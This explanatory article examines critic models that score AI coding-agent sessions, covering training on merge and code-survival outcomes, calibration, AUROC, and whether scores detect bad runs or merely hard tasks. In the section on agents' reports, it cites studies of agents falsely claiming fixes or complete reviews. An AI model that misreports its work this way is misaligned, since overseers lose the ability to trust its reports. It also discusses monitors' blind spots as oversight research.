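# Showing users automated performance scores for AI agent sessions: critic models, feedback and oversight

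## What a session score is and what it is for

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a file editor, a command line or a browser. Some agent products also run a second model, called a critic, which reads the record of the agent's work and rates its quality or estimates its chance of success. The user sees the result beside the work as a session score, which can be a percentage, a colour or a mark out of five. A product can also show an estimate from the agent itself. The score is meant to help with oversight, which is a person's ability to notice what an agent did wrong and to correct, stop or reject it. Scores are most developed for coding agents, so most of the evidence comes from software.

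### One task, from request to merge

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in an online shop's software that puts the wrong date on orders placed late in the evening. The agent searches the code, finds a faulty time-zone conversion in the file that builds the order list, corrects it and runs the existing tests. They pass, and the agent writes that it has fixed the bug. But the shop's invoices use their own copy of the faulty conversion, and no test covers orders placed that late.

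A session is everything that passes between a developer and an agent during a piece of work, including the results of the agent's commands. A critic reads the trajectory, which is the recorded sequence of messages, actions and results. Because one session can hold several requests, *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides trajectories into segments. A segment starts with a user's message u, alternates the agent's actions a with the resulting observations o, and ends when the agent declares that it has finished: (u, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, a_T), where a_T is the finishing action.

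The critic then runs. The one that Wang and colleagues built for OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, takes about a second, while a large reasoning model takes 17 seconds to fill in the same rubric, a fixed list of features such as "insufficient testing". According to *Critic*, a page of the OpenHands documentation, the predicted likelihood of success appears directly below the agent's message, and the user can expand it to see labels such as incomplete changes or missing validation.

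Suppose the shop's developer sees 46% there, with a label for missing validation. The developer opens the change, notices that no test covers a late order and asks for one, which starts a second segment. The new test leads the agent to the invoices, which it corrects, and the next score is 81%. The developer commits the work and opens a pull request, which asks colleagues to inspect the change before it joins the shared code. Two days later a colleague merges it. The merge is the first thing close to a verdict on the work, but it is still only an outcome proxy, a measurable event that stands in for success. Both scores came before the merge and were based only on the record.

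Sometimes the critic does not get the whole record either. Real segments in Wang and colleagues' data average 38,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and a tenth of the segments exceed 69,000. Their critic accepts at most 64,000 tokens and drops the oldest part of any longer segment. The user's request comes at the start of a segment, so the critic may judge the longest segments without seeing what the user asked for.

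### Why anyone wants a score

Agents write code much faster than people can read it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, matching each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Agents that work alongside the developer increased lines of code written by 741% and pull requests by 65%, but releases of finished software by only 20%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller effect on releases to the human steps between writing code and releasing it, including review. However, they had few ways to measure quality, and some of the extra code may not have been worth releasing.

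Reports from individual companies show the same trend. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that at Meta the code in each change grew by 106% in a year and the number of changes per developer by 51%, which makes roughly three times as much code to read per developer. The share of changes reviewed within a day has been falling. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August agents in the company's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every human working day. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review. In it, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote.

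It is less clear that more automated judgement reduces anyone's workload. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at one large software company and found no correlation between using AI for review and having less difficulty keeping up with the volume. Perhaps teams with the worst backlogs are more likely to use AI review, which would hide a benefit. Still, we can't assume that providing a score saves time.

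Volume matters more because ordinary work seldom ends with a test that settles whether the session succeeded. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench, a standard collection of real GitHub issues, include tests that decide whether each attempt succeeded. Wang and colleagues collected 151,837 segments of real use and could link only 6% of them to the outcome of a pull request. For 4%, they could compute code survival, the share of a segment's lines that remain in the final merged change.

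The failures that remain when agents do the work are also hard to see. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) compared agents with chatbots in a neighbouring field. Agents removed almost all the loud failures, in which the script does not run or does not return every result, but only about half of the silent ones, in which the script runs and returns a wrong value. A user who checks only that the script runs will therefore miss most of the remaining failures.

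### Tests, reviews and the agent's own word

A unit test runs a piece of code and compares the result with an expected one. It checks that result exactly but checks nothing else, which is how the shop's tests could all pass while the invoices stayed wrong. The OpenHands critic makes a prediction from the record without running anything. The prediction can be wrong about any part of the work, but it can draw on signs that no test covers, such as an agent that skipped testing or misread the request. Beyond passing tests, Wang and colleagues also want a successful change to be correct, reviewable and maintainable, and to reduce the user's work, which would be hard to measure with a unit test.

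A written review gives reasons. The critic in Jules, Google's coding agent, writes reviews of this kind. *Meet Jules’ sharpest critic and most valuable ally* (Korevec, Hassen and Zhang, 2025) gives examples of its remarks, including one about a function whose definition changed without handling all its parameters. Jules revises the code in response before the user sees it. The critics in *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) also write advice to a coding agent instead of a grade, and with that advice six agents improved their rates of resolved benchmark issues by 5.6% to 16.0%. Anyone can check such a remark against the code, but a session's outcome can't show that a score of "46%" was wrong, because either outcome is consistent with it. Scores are quicker to use, though, because a person can compare twenty of them at a glance.

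The agent also writes a closing message, and in the shop it wrote that the bug was gone. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 such reports from real sessions against the records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In one session, the agent reported that its change ensured certain database tables would exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's routine was discarding every database command it should have run.

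Agents' reports of their own thoroughness are also unreliable. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on reviewing sets of files with planted defects. In 67.9% of runs the agent did not look at every file, and in 80.4% of those runs its final response claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed completeness missed the planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read from every file.

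A critic can compare the agent's closing message with its earlier actions, which is much of the case for having one. But the closing message is also part of the trajectory the critic scores, and Yang and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI judges relied on confident closing language. A critic with that weakness repeats the agent's own claim to the user as a percentage.

### Ten sessions

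One session cannot show whether a score is any good, but a batch can. Take ten sessions, six of which succeed. The base rate, the share of sessions that succeed before anyone considers a score, is 60%. A critic gives five of them 80% and the other five 40%:

| Score | Sessions | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 40% | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. Four of the five sessions at 80% succeeded, and two of the five at 40%, so this critic is perfectly calibrated on these ten. (Ten sessions would be far too few to establish that in practice.)

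AUROC, which some papers write as AUC, is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Ties usually count as half, as in the formula in *Continue or Restart?* (2026). Six successes and four failures make 24 success-failure pairs. The success scores higher in 12 of them (80% against 40%), the failure scores higher in 2, and the other 10 are ties. The AUROC is therefore (12 + 5) / 24, or 0.71, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

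Either calibration or ranking can easily get worse while the other stays the same. If every 80% becomes 99% and every 40% becomes 95%, all the pairs keep their order and the AUROC is still 0.71, but a user who believes the scores will expect hardly any failures in a batch that has four. If all ten sessions get 60% instead, calibration is perfect again, but the AUROC drops to 0.5 and the user can't tell one session from another by its score.

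A critic has to beat the base rate. Calling all ten sessions successes is right six times out of ten and takes no skill. Similarly, in one of Wang and colleagues' tests, a critic with an AUROC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, was right for about 75% of the segments for which it predicted a merge. It predicted a merge for nearly every segment, and about three quarters of the segments did end in one.

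Base rates also differ between kinds of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimated its agents succeed at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs and 25% of jobs writing the code that serves models to users. A score of 60% would be low for a monitoring job but very high for a job writing serving code.

### From picking a winner to scoring a session

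The word "critic" comes from reinforcement learning, the training of models by trial and reward, where an "actor" proposes and a "critic" evaluates. OpenHands first used its critic to choose among several attempts at each problem in a benchmark. Wang's *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* (April 2025) reported that OpenHands' agent solved 60.6% of the problems with one attempt each and 66.4% with five. OpenHands discarded attempts that failed certain tests and kept the one that the critic scored highest. The critic scored every step of a run as well as the end, and Wang announced that OpenHands was working these signals into the product. In August 2025, Google added its critic, which gives written feedback, to Jules. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (March 2026) presented a critic trained on real sessions.

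Picking the best of five attempts at one problem only requires ranking them. If every score were twenty points too high, the same attempt would still be picked. Products use the score for several purposes at once, and these require more than a ranking.

### Three uses of one number

A user reads the score to decide which sessions to check. Someone with ten finished sessions and time to check five needs the failures to have the lowest scores, even when the tasks are unrelated. With the critic in the table, checking the five sessions scored at 40% finds three of the four failures. The fourth is the most harmful because its 80% score led the user to skip it. Calibration also matters once the user adopts a rule such as merging anything above 75% without reading it.

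The same score can send the agent back to work. OpenHands' *Critic (Experimental)* documents an optional mode, off by default, in which a score below 60% sends the agent a message with its predicted likelihood of success and an instruction to check each requirement and finish the task. A single issue above 75% also triggers the message, so a session at 70% overall goes back if the critic puts insufficient testing at 82%. The loop runs at most three times unless the user changes the limit. This use requires that better attempts at the same task score higher than poor ones, and that the critic names the real issue. In the ten sessions, the 60% threshold sends back five. Two of those had already succeeded, and the agent may spoil a good change while looking for a fault in it. Repeated tries also favour changes that raise the score, whether or not they improve the code.

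Finally, an organisation can average these judgements over thousands of sessions to learn whether its agents are improving. OpenAI ran an AI classifier over its researchers' sessions from January to July 2026 and found that success rates generally rose. Mistakes about single sessions do little harm here if they cancel out, but the critic has to err in the same way in July as it did in January. If newer agents write more persuasive closing messages and the critic gives credit for them, the average rises even if the work is no better. The mix of tasks can also change. OpenAI's researchers handed over longer jobs as the year went on, so OpenAI split the results by how long a person would have needed. It also left out sessions with uncertain outcomes, which may not have succeeded as often as the rest. A critic that gave all ten sessions in the table 60% would not help the user or the agent, but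 it would get the organisation's average exactly right until the true rate changed.

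## Training a critic on real sessions

A critic learns from examples of agent work with known outcomes. Ordinary work seldom has a clear outcome, so someone has to infer it from what later happened to the code. Wang and colleagues did this for the OpenHands critic and published the method, the rubric and the model, so readers can follow each step.

### Cutting conversations into segments

Wang and colleagues start with a log of time-stamped calls to the agent's language model, each recorded with its input messages and output. They sort the calls by time and divide them into segments. A new segment begins when the earlier messages no longer match those of the previous call, for instance because the software has condensed a long conversation, or when the agent's tools change, as after an upgrade. In the rare cases where the record of the agent's "finish" call is missing, a final answer with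 no further calls marks the end of the segment instead. The 151,837 segments came from 38,241 conversations, or about four per conversation.

A benchmark run has one request and one verdict, but in real use a second message often corrects the first attempt, and what finally happens to the code depends on both. Wang and colleagues therefore organize their data in levels. Each pull request contains commits (saved sets of changes), and they trace each commit back to the segment that produced it.

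Users can be asked whether a session succeeded, but their ratings can reflect a surface impression or a stray click, or miss a bug they have not found yet. Careful raters also disagree. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 real coding sessions in *SWE-chat*, and two of the researchers independently scored 90 sessions from 0 to 100. They ranked the sessions similarly (a rank correlation of 0.76), but their agreement on the scores themselves was only 0.50, where 1 is perfect.

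### Linking code to segments

Merging is the coarser of the two outcomes. Every segment linked to a pull request gets the same label, so a segment whose work the agent later discarded still counts as a success if the final version is merged. Code survival scores each segment separately, which requires knowing which segment wrote which lines.

The evidence for this comes mostly from the output of the agent's commands. Git, the program that records versions of code, prints an identifier when it creates a commit. Wang and colleagues collect these identifiers, along with those from certain merge messages and from commits that name OpenHands as co-author, and match them against the commits in the pull request. When the evidence is ambiguous, they leave the segment without a survival label to avoid assigning a wrong one. In the online shop example, the developer committed the work by hand, so neither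 segment would have received a label.

Suppose instead that the agent had committed its work at the end of each segment. For a segment s with commits c,

survival(s) = Σ lines_in_final(c) / Σ lines_total(c)

A segment's survival is the fraction of lines added or modified by its commits that are still in the final merged change. A line survives if the final change has the same text in the same file, with the same type of change. Suppose the agent's first commit changes ten lines in the order list. In the second segment, the agent writes 30 lines, including a time-zone function shared by the order list and the invoices. This function replaces four of the first ten lines. Survival is 0.6 (6/10) for the first segment and 1 (30/30) for the second, while the merge label is 1 for both.

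The first segment's lower score looks right because that segment left the invoices wrong, but this is a coincidence. If the agent had corrected the invoices without changing the order list again, all ten lines would have survived, and the first segment would have scored 1 despite leaving half the bug in place.

Of the segments, 5,349 (4%) have a survival label and 9,750 (6%) have a merge label. Wang and colleagues set aside 1,547 segments from 386 conversations for testing. All have a merge label and 1,083 also have a survival label, so every test segment led to a pull request. Users see scores on all kinds of segments, but the tests on real outcomes don't cover the 94% without a merge label.

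### Twenty-four labels from a larger model

A few thousand outcomes are not much to train on, so Wang and colleagues added training targets that every segment can have. They gave samples of real conversations and benchmark runs to two models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and asked which behaviours separated successful from unsuccessful work. Experts then merged, split and redefined the candidates until 24 features remained. Thirteen describe the agent's behaviour, such as misunderstanding the request, skipping tests or repeating the same failed action three times or more. Nine describe the user's next message, including its sentiment, corrections and requests to undo the work. The last two record infrastructure failures, one for outside faults and one for those the agent caused.

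o3 then marked the segments. Its instructions were to back each issue with specific evidence, preferably a short quotation, and to answer "false" when in doubt. It saw the user's next message where there was one, but never the fate of the pull request, which would have let the outcome leak into the labels. The critic has less to go on, because a segment ends before the user replies. For the nine features about the reply, it has to forecast how the user will react.

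Wang and colleagues use o3's labels only to train the critic. OpenHands could in principle show the labels to users directly, but o3 is much slower than the critic, and they also consider it too expensive to run at scale. In a test on only ten segments, the large model took 17 seconds per segment and the critic took about one.

### Training on both targets

The critic starts from Qwen3-4B, an open language model with 4 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues add an output layer that gives one probability for success and one for each rubric feature, and train the model on both at once. Every segment is used to train the rubric predictions, but only segments with a known outcome are used to train the success prediction. The researchers hope that a model trained to recognise untested or half-finished work in 150,000 segments will need fewer known outcomes to learn to predict success. The training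 data also include 4,238 runs from SWE-Gym, a collection of software tasks that come with tests.

For a yes-or-no target, the training penalty is −ln(p) if the right answer is yes and −ln(1 − p) if it is no, where p is the predicted probability of yes. If a critic gives a failed segment a 46% chance of success, the penalty is −ln(0.54), or 0.62. If it gives 95%, the penalty is 3.0. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty, which discourages confident mistakes most.

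Survival is a fraction, though, so a yes-or-no label needs a cutoff. Wang and colleagues tried two cutoffs, and also tried having the critic predict the fraction itself. The shop's first segment, with a survival of 0.6, is a failure if every line must survive and a success if half the lines are enough. If the critic predicts the fraction, the target for this segment is 0.6.

According to the OpenHands model card, the released model has 25 rubric outputs instead of the 24 in the paper. It also accepts inputs of up to 256,000 tokens, which would keep the user's request in the input for far more of the long segments, but it was trained only on inputs of up to 64,000 tokens.

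### How well the critic predicts real outcomes

Wang and colleagues tested each critic on the outcome it was trained to predict. These are the AUROCs on the real segments:

| Training | Merge | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark runs only | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Real outcomes, no rubric | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Real outcomes and rubric | 0.58 | 0.69 (every line must survive) |
| | | 0.54 (half the lines are enough) |
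| | | 0.51 (predict the fraction) |

The critics trained only on benchmarks were no better than guessing. Wang and colleagues conclude that passing unit tests is a poor match for what happens to code in real projects. They may well be right, but critics trained the same way scored only 0.59 on SWE-bench runs, where unit tests decide success. So part of the failure could come from a weak critic rather than from the difference between benchmarks and real work.

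The best critic's AUROC of 0.69 is close to the 0.71 of the imaginary critic in the ten-session example. That is useful for deciding which sessions to check first, but the critic still ranks the failure above the success in about three pairs out of ten. In *The Verification Stack*, Wang and Smith (2026) tell prospective users that the critic predicts production outcomes with "a high accuracy". They give no figure and refer to an earlier OpenHands post, in which the highest AUROC on real outcomes is the same 0.69.

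A new test might not reproduce the 0.69. Wang and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but with 1,083 test segments the margin of error is around 0.03 in either direction, and probably wider because segments from the same pull request are not independent. OpenHands also says it chose this version partly because of the AUROC comparison, and the best of several critics on one test set will usually do a little worse on the next.

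The result also depends heavily on choices that could easily have been different. With the rubric kept, the critic scores 0.54 if code that only half survives counts as a success, and 0.51, barely better than chance, if it has to predict the exact fraction that survives. For merges, adding the rubric lowered the critic's score from 0.64 to 0.58. Wang and colleagues kept the rubric partly because it helped their critics choose among several attempts at a benchmark problem, which is a different task from predicting what happens to real work.

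OpenHands cites the survival critic's score of 0.69, against 0.58 for the merge critic, as evidence that survival is the better training signal. But without the rubric the two critics score almost the same, 0.65 and 0.64, and with or without it, each critic was scored on its own outcome. A fairer test would score both on the same outcome, or on a sample of segments that people had judged.

### What the issue labels are worth

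Since OpenHands passes issue labels on to users and agents, it matters whether they point to work that fails. For each label, Wang and colleagues computed

Δ = P(success | label present) − P(success | label absent)

using o3's labels. In percentage points, some of the differences are:

| Label | SWE-bench | SWE-Gym | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood intention | −25 | −16 | −5 |
| Incomplete implementation | −21 | −21 | +1 |
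| Insufficient testing | −21 | −14 | −1 |
| Loop behavior | −20 | −19 | +6 |
| Insufficient debugging | −18 | −15 | +2 |
| Insufficient analysis | −15 | −15 | −4 |
| File management errors | −2 | −3 | +6 |

On benchmarks, most of these labels are clear warnings. In real use, the differences for incomplete implementation, insufficient testing and insufficient debugging are too small to distinguish from zero, although o3 had marked each of them in more than a thousand segments. Misunderstood intention and insufficient analysis still go with failure, but much more weakly. Segments with loop behavior succeeded more often than the rest, and chance is an unlikely explanation. (Wang and colleagues do not specify whether success in the last column means a merge or the survival of at least half the lines.)

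Agents that repeat failed actions probably appear to do better because the comparison includes only segments with a recorded outcome. A user who watches an agent repeat itself may give up before the session produces a pull request, which leaves only the looping segments in which something eventually worked. Similarly, an incomplete first attempt can share credit for the success of the follow-up that completed it, as in the shop example. Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker effects to noisy outcomes and the difficulty of dividing credit among several turns.

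Either the labels are poor signs of failure in real work, or they are sound and the outcomes are too crude to show it. Deciding between these explanations would require human judgements of the segments, which Wang and colleagues did not collect. They compared the critic's labels only with o3's, and the average AUROC was 0.78. The critic did best on loop behavior (0.94) and much worse on improper tool use (0.66). They describe this as a test of consistency rather than correctness. The number of segments tested is also unclear, because they report 1,547 but their counts imply about 3,550.

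A user who reads "insufficient testing: 82%" is therefore seeing the critic's estimate of what o3 would have marked. The label can still be useful, because anyone can open the change and check whether the tests are there, which is how the shop's developer found the gap. But most labels give the user little reason to expect a real change to fail. One label in OpenHands' own example, "Missing Error Handling", isn't among the paper's 24 features.

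The strongest warning sign in real use was a user's request to remove or revert the work, which was associated with a 13-point lower success rate. This is expected, since code that a user asks to delete usually doesn't survive. The request also comes too late to inform the score for that segment, which the user sees before replying.

### Merge decisions as a measure of success

Projects reject changes for many reasons besides quality. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 353 rejected pull requests from five coding agents (OpenHands was not one of them). They found a clear failure by the agent in 35.7%. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as duplicated work or inactivity, and the remaining 33.1% had no visible reason. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) looked at 600 rejections and found problems in the code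 itself in 22%, while 38% had closed without meaningful human involvement.

The mix also varies by agent. In Peralta and colleagues' sample, clear failures made up 47.8% of rejections for OpenAI's Codex but only 24.2% for Devin, which works more autonomously. A critic trained on merges could therefore learn to recognise the habits of particular projects and users as well as the quality of the work.

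Merge labels also overstate success, though by less, because they give the agent full credit even when a reviewer helped. Of 364 merged pull requests, 15.4% needed a reviewer's feedback or commits before merging. The reviewers mostly dealt with missing tests, the configuration of automated checks and local conventions.

Mislabelled rejections make a critic look worse than it is. Imagine one that ranks true successes above true failures 80% of the time, and suppose that sound but rejected changes get the same range of scores as merged ones. If r is the share of rejections that are real failures, the critic's AUROC against merge labels is

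r × 0.80 + (1 − r) × 0.50

Based on figures from Peralta and colleagues, r is between 0.357 (if none of the unexplained rejections were failures) and 0.688 (if all of them were). The measured AUROC would then be between 0.61 and 0.71. A merge-trained critic with an AUROC of 0.64 may therefore be considerably better at spotting bad work than its score indicates. But it could also have reached 0.64 by learning which kinds of requests projects tend to merge, and merge labels alone aren't enough to tell which happened.

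### What surviving lines leave out

Survival avoids some of this noise, but the OpenHands measure covers only the period from commit to merge. It misses code that the user discarded before the commit and repairs that somebody had to make after the merge. Baumann and colleagues found that 59.4% of the code agents produced in the sessions they studied reached a commit, and that most of the rest was code the user chose not to keep.

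Many useful sessions produce no commit from the agent. In a quarter of the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, people wrote all the committed code themselves and used the agent for help with understanding, debugging or version control. Understanding existing code was the most common specific request, at 18.2% of prompts. Sessions without a commit from the agent get no survival label in the OpenHands data, but the critic can still score them. A user who asks why an invoice has the wrong date then sees a score from a critic whose outcome labels came from sessions in which the agent changed code.

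The same gap hides some of the worst failures. When a user abandons a session and commits nothing, there are no lines to count, so the segment has no survival label instead of a survival of 0. Similarly, the logging tool behind Baumann and colleagues' data misses sessions whose output the user abandons entirely. They estimated that the average success rating in their data, assigned by a language model, would fall from 73.2 out of 100 to 65.9 if these missing sessions made up 10% of all sessions and each deserved a zero, and to 51.2 if they made up 30%. Missing these examples is a serious weakness in a score that should warn people about bad sessions.

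A line can also disappear for reasons unrelated to its quality. The OpenHands formula matches lines by file and text, so moving a correct function to another file counts as losing it. It is unclear how often this happens before a merge. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 pieces of agent code that users had deleted before committing, and only eight reappeared in some recognisable form, so most code deleted at that stage is removed rather than moved. Users may still have deleted some correct code because they changed plans.

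In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed merged code in 215 open-source projects for at least five months. Weighting every pull request equally, they found that later commits changed or deleted 24.1% of the lines from supervised assistants such as Copilot, 38.0% of Devin's and 34.5% of those written by people. Of the commits that modified agent code, 35.6% fixed bugs, 38.3% made improvements or added features, and 11.7% adapted the code to changes around it. Extending the survival measure past the merge would catch some delayed failures, but it would also penalise code that people were building on.

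Survival figures also depend on how researchers count. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), Rahman, Begoug and Shihab ran 88 versions of the analysis on the same projects. Across projects, people modified Devin's code sooner than human code in 15 of 22 versions when each line counted as independent evidence, but in only 3 when the analysis accounted for lines in the same project tending to change together. The OpenHands critic's AUROC similarly ranged from 0.51 to 0.69 depending on how Wang and colleagues turned survival into a target.

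Code that survives can still do harm. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran automated code checkers on code before and after each of about 300,000 commits by AI tools. Of the newly introduced issues they could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project. Most were matters of style or structure, but some were bugs. In one Intel project, GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant that it never defined, and the resulting error stayed in the code for more than three weeks. Such a line counts as a success under the survival formula if it is in the merged change.

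Higher survival can coincide with less safe code. In sessions where agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code, 65.0% of the agents' output reached a commit, compared with 55.9% where people and agents shared the writing. But Baumann and colleagues' security scanner found 0.47 new problems per 1,000 lines in the commits written almost entirely by agents, compared with 0.15 in the shared ones and 0.12 where people wrote everything. They point out that users may have kept more of the agents' code because it suited the task better, or because they checked it less closely. If they checked it less closely, a critic trained on survival would learn to give high scores to poorly reviewed code.

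## Testing whether the score detects a bad run or only a hard task

A low score can mean that the agent did something wrong, that most agents fail this task, or that this agent fails most tasks. A user who sees a score of 46% will probably assume the first. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) separates these causes because each calls for a different response. If the issue is hard, the user should stop the agent or take over the work. If the model is weak, a stronger one may help. Trying again with the same agent makes sense only after a bad run, when the agent could have solved the issue but this attempt went wrong.

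Users can often tell that a task is hard, and they usually know which model they are using, but they can't know how a run went without reading the work. A score that only tracks difficulty doesn't give them this information, and it would stay the same if the agent started doing worse work on the same tasks.

### Twenty runs of two tasks

We can't tell from AUROC over a batch of unrelated sessions whether a critic detects bad runs or only hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two tasks from Django, a framework for building websites. The same agent attempted each task ten times, and it solved one task nine times and the other once.

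Suppose a predictor gives every run of the first task 90% and every run of the second 10%, without looking at any of them. The 20 runs contain ten successes and ten failures, which make 100 pairs:

| Pair | Number | Predictor's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the easy task, failure on the hard one | 81 | Right |
| Success on the hard task, failure on the easy one | 1 | Wrong |
| Success and failure on the same task | 18 | Tie |

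With ties counting as half, the AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100, or 0.90. Within either task it is 0.50, because all ten runs have the same score. The predictor's scores separate the harder task from the easier one but don't distinguish failed runs from successful runs of the same task.

The 0.90 is a pooled AUROC, because it puts runs of different tasks together. If w is the share of success-failure pairs in which both runs are attempts at the same task by the same model, then

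pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × cross-task AUROC

In the Django example, w is 0.18 and the cross-task AUROC is 81/82, or 0.988, so the pooled AUROC is 0.18 × 0.50 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90. The within-task AUROC is an average over tasks, weighted by the number of success-failure pairs in each, so tasks that the agent always solves or always fails don't count. When there are several models, the "cross-task" pairs also include runs of the same task by different models.

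With more tasks, w becomes very small. It is about 0.0007 in one of the datasets that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used, which has 500 tasks and ten attempts at each. If a predictor's ranking within tasks went from chance to perfect and its ranking across tasks stayed the same, its pooled AUROC would rise by only 0.0003.

If every task has only one attempt, w is zero. The test of the OpenHands critic on real segments is close to this case, since users rarely give an agent the same request twice. The critic's AUROC of 0.69 could therefore come from assessing the agent's work well, or from recognising the kinds of requests and projects in which code tends to survive.

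Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, reconstructed a published test in which a simple classifier uses a language model's internal activity to predict whether its answer to a mathematics problem will be correct. After the model had written four tokens, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.849 when attempts at all problems were pooled, but 0.496, about chance, when it compared attempts at the same problem.

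### What repeated attempts reveal

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues collected about 164,000 recorded runs in which agents attempted the same tasks several times. Most were coding tasks. The largest dataset has 80,036 runs of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, with three Llama 3 models. Another has 67,074 runs of OpenHands with Qwen3-Coder-480B on 6,306 tasks.

They trained predictors on features of the run so far, such as message lengths, error messages, repetition and the words used. For comparison, they built a "difficulty oracle", which never reads the run and scores it by how often the same model failed the same task. These are the results on the SWE-agent runs:

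| What the predictor sees | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| No turns (difficulty oracle) | 0.945 | 0.500 |

The within-task figures rise as the run goes on. Part of the rise could come from short runs dropping out, since fewer than half of the runs last 20 turns. But among runs that lasted at least ten turns, the figure still rose from 0.509 after the first turn to 0.598 after the tenth, so the predictors were detecting some real signs of trouble.

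Within-task AUROC showed no such rise on the OpenHands runs. It stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from turn 2 to turn 20, while the pooled figure was about 0.66 throughout. A team that looked only at the pooled figure would have thought the score was a mediocre detector of failing runs, but it was no better than chance at telling failing runs from successful ones on the same task.

The strength of the agent's model may explain the difference between the two datasets. In a third dataset with 17 models, within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model but only 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. Weak agents may fail in obvious ways, such as repeating an error, while strong agents' failed runs look much like their successful ones. The figures for single models are rough because the dataset has only about 1,000 same-task pairs across all 17. Still, the trend across models is unlikely to be chance,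 and failed runs were also harder to detect for the larger Llama models than for the smaller ones. If this trend continues, bad runs will become harder for critics to detect as agents improve.

No product could use the difficulty oracle, because it needs the results of other attempts at the same task. It shows how much of a pooled AUROC difficulty could explain, but it doesn't prove that any particular critic relies on difficulty. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also built a predictor from the issue's text and the project's name, which reached only about 0.60 on the two large datasets. However, they cite earlier work by Ge and colleagues that used only information available before the run and reached 0.841 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems checked by people.

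Published monitors showed the same pattern. One of them, EarlyEval, had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had done anything. Within tasks, its AUROC was exactly 0.50 at that point and stayed between 0.45 and 0.52 over the first five steps.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also estimated how good a monitor has to be before stopping runs early helps. They replayed recorded runs of 250 tasks under a fixed token budget, which a program allocated to the tasks it rated most worth attempting. They added simulated monitors that could stop a run after five turns. The extra monitor increased the number of solved tasks only when its within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. Real monitors reached only 0.50 to 0.55 that early. A weaker score can be enough for a person choosing which finished sessions to read, because a false alarm takes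 up some reading time but doesn't throw away good work.

### Seven models and the case for retrying

Shi and Assunção studied 3,492 runs by seven newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on SWE-bench Verified. The two studies are not fully independent, because Assunção co-wrote both. Each model had attempted each issue once. The study's predictors used only the first 10, 20 or 40 steps of a run, without the issue's text or the model's name.

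On the runs still going at step 20, the predictors had a pooled AUROC of about 0.62. A score based only on how many of 16 other models had failed on the issue reached 0.92. With only one run per model on each issue, Shi and Assunção couldn't compare repeated attempts by the same model, but they could compare different models on the same issue. In that comparison, a score based only on each model's overall failure rate reached an AUROC of 0.72, against about 0.60 for the predictors.

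They then split these same-issue pairs by which model had failed. When the weaker model failed and the stronger one succeeded, the predictors ranked the runs correctly 68% to 69% of the time. When the stronger model failed, they were right only 42% of the time. A predictor that detected how well a run was going should beat 50% in both cases. These predictors had apparently learned to recognise the better models by their style of work, although they weren't given the models' identities.

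Finally, Shi and Assunção combined the difficulty score with the model's identity and tested whether adding a trajectory predictor improved the ranking. In all 18 versions they tried, AUROC changed by less than 0.02, the limit they had set beforehand for a change that mattered. In one typical version, the change was −0.001.

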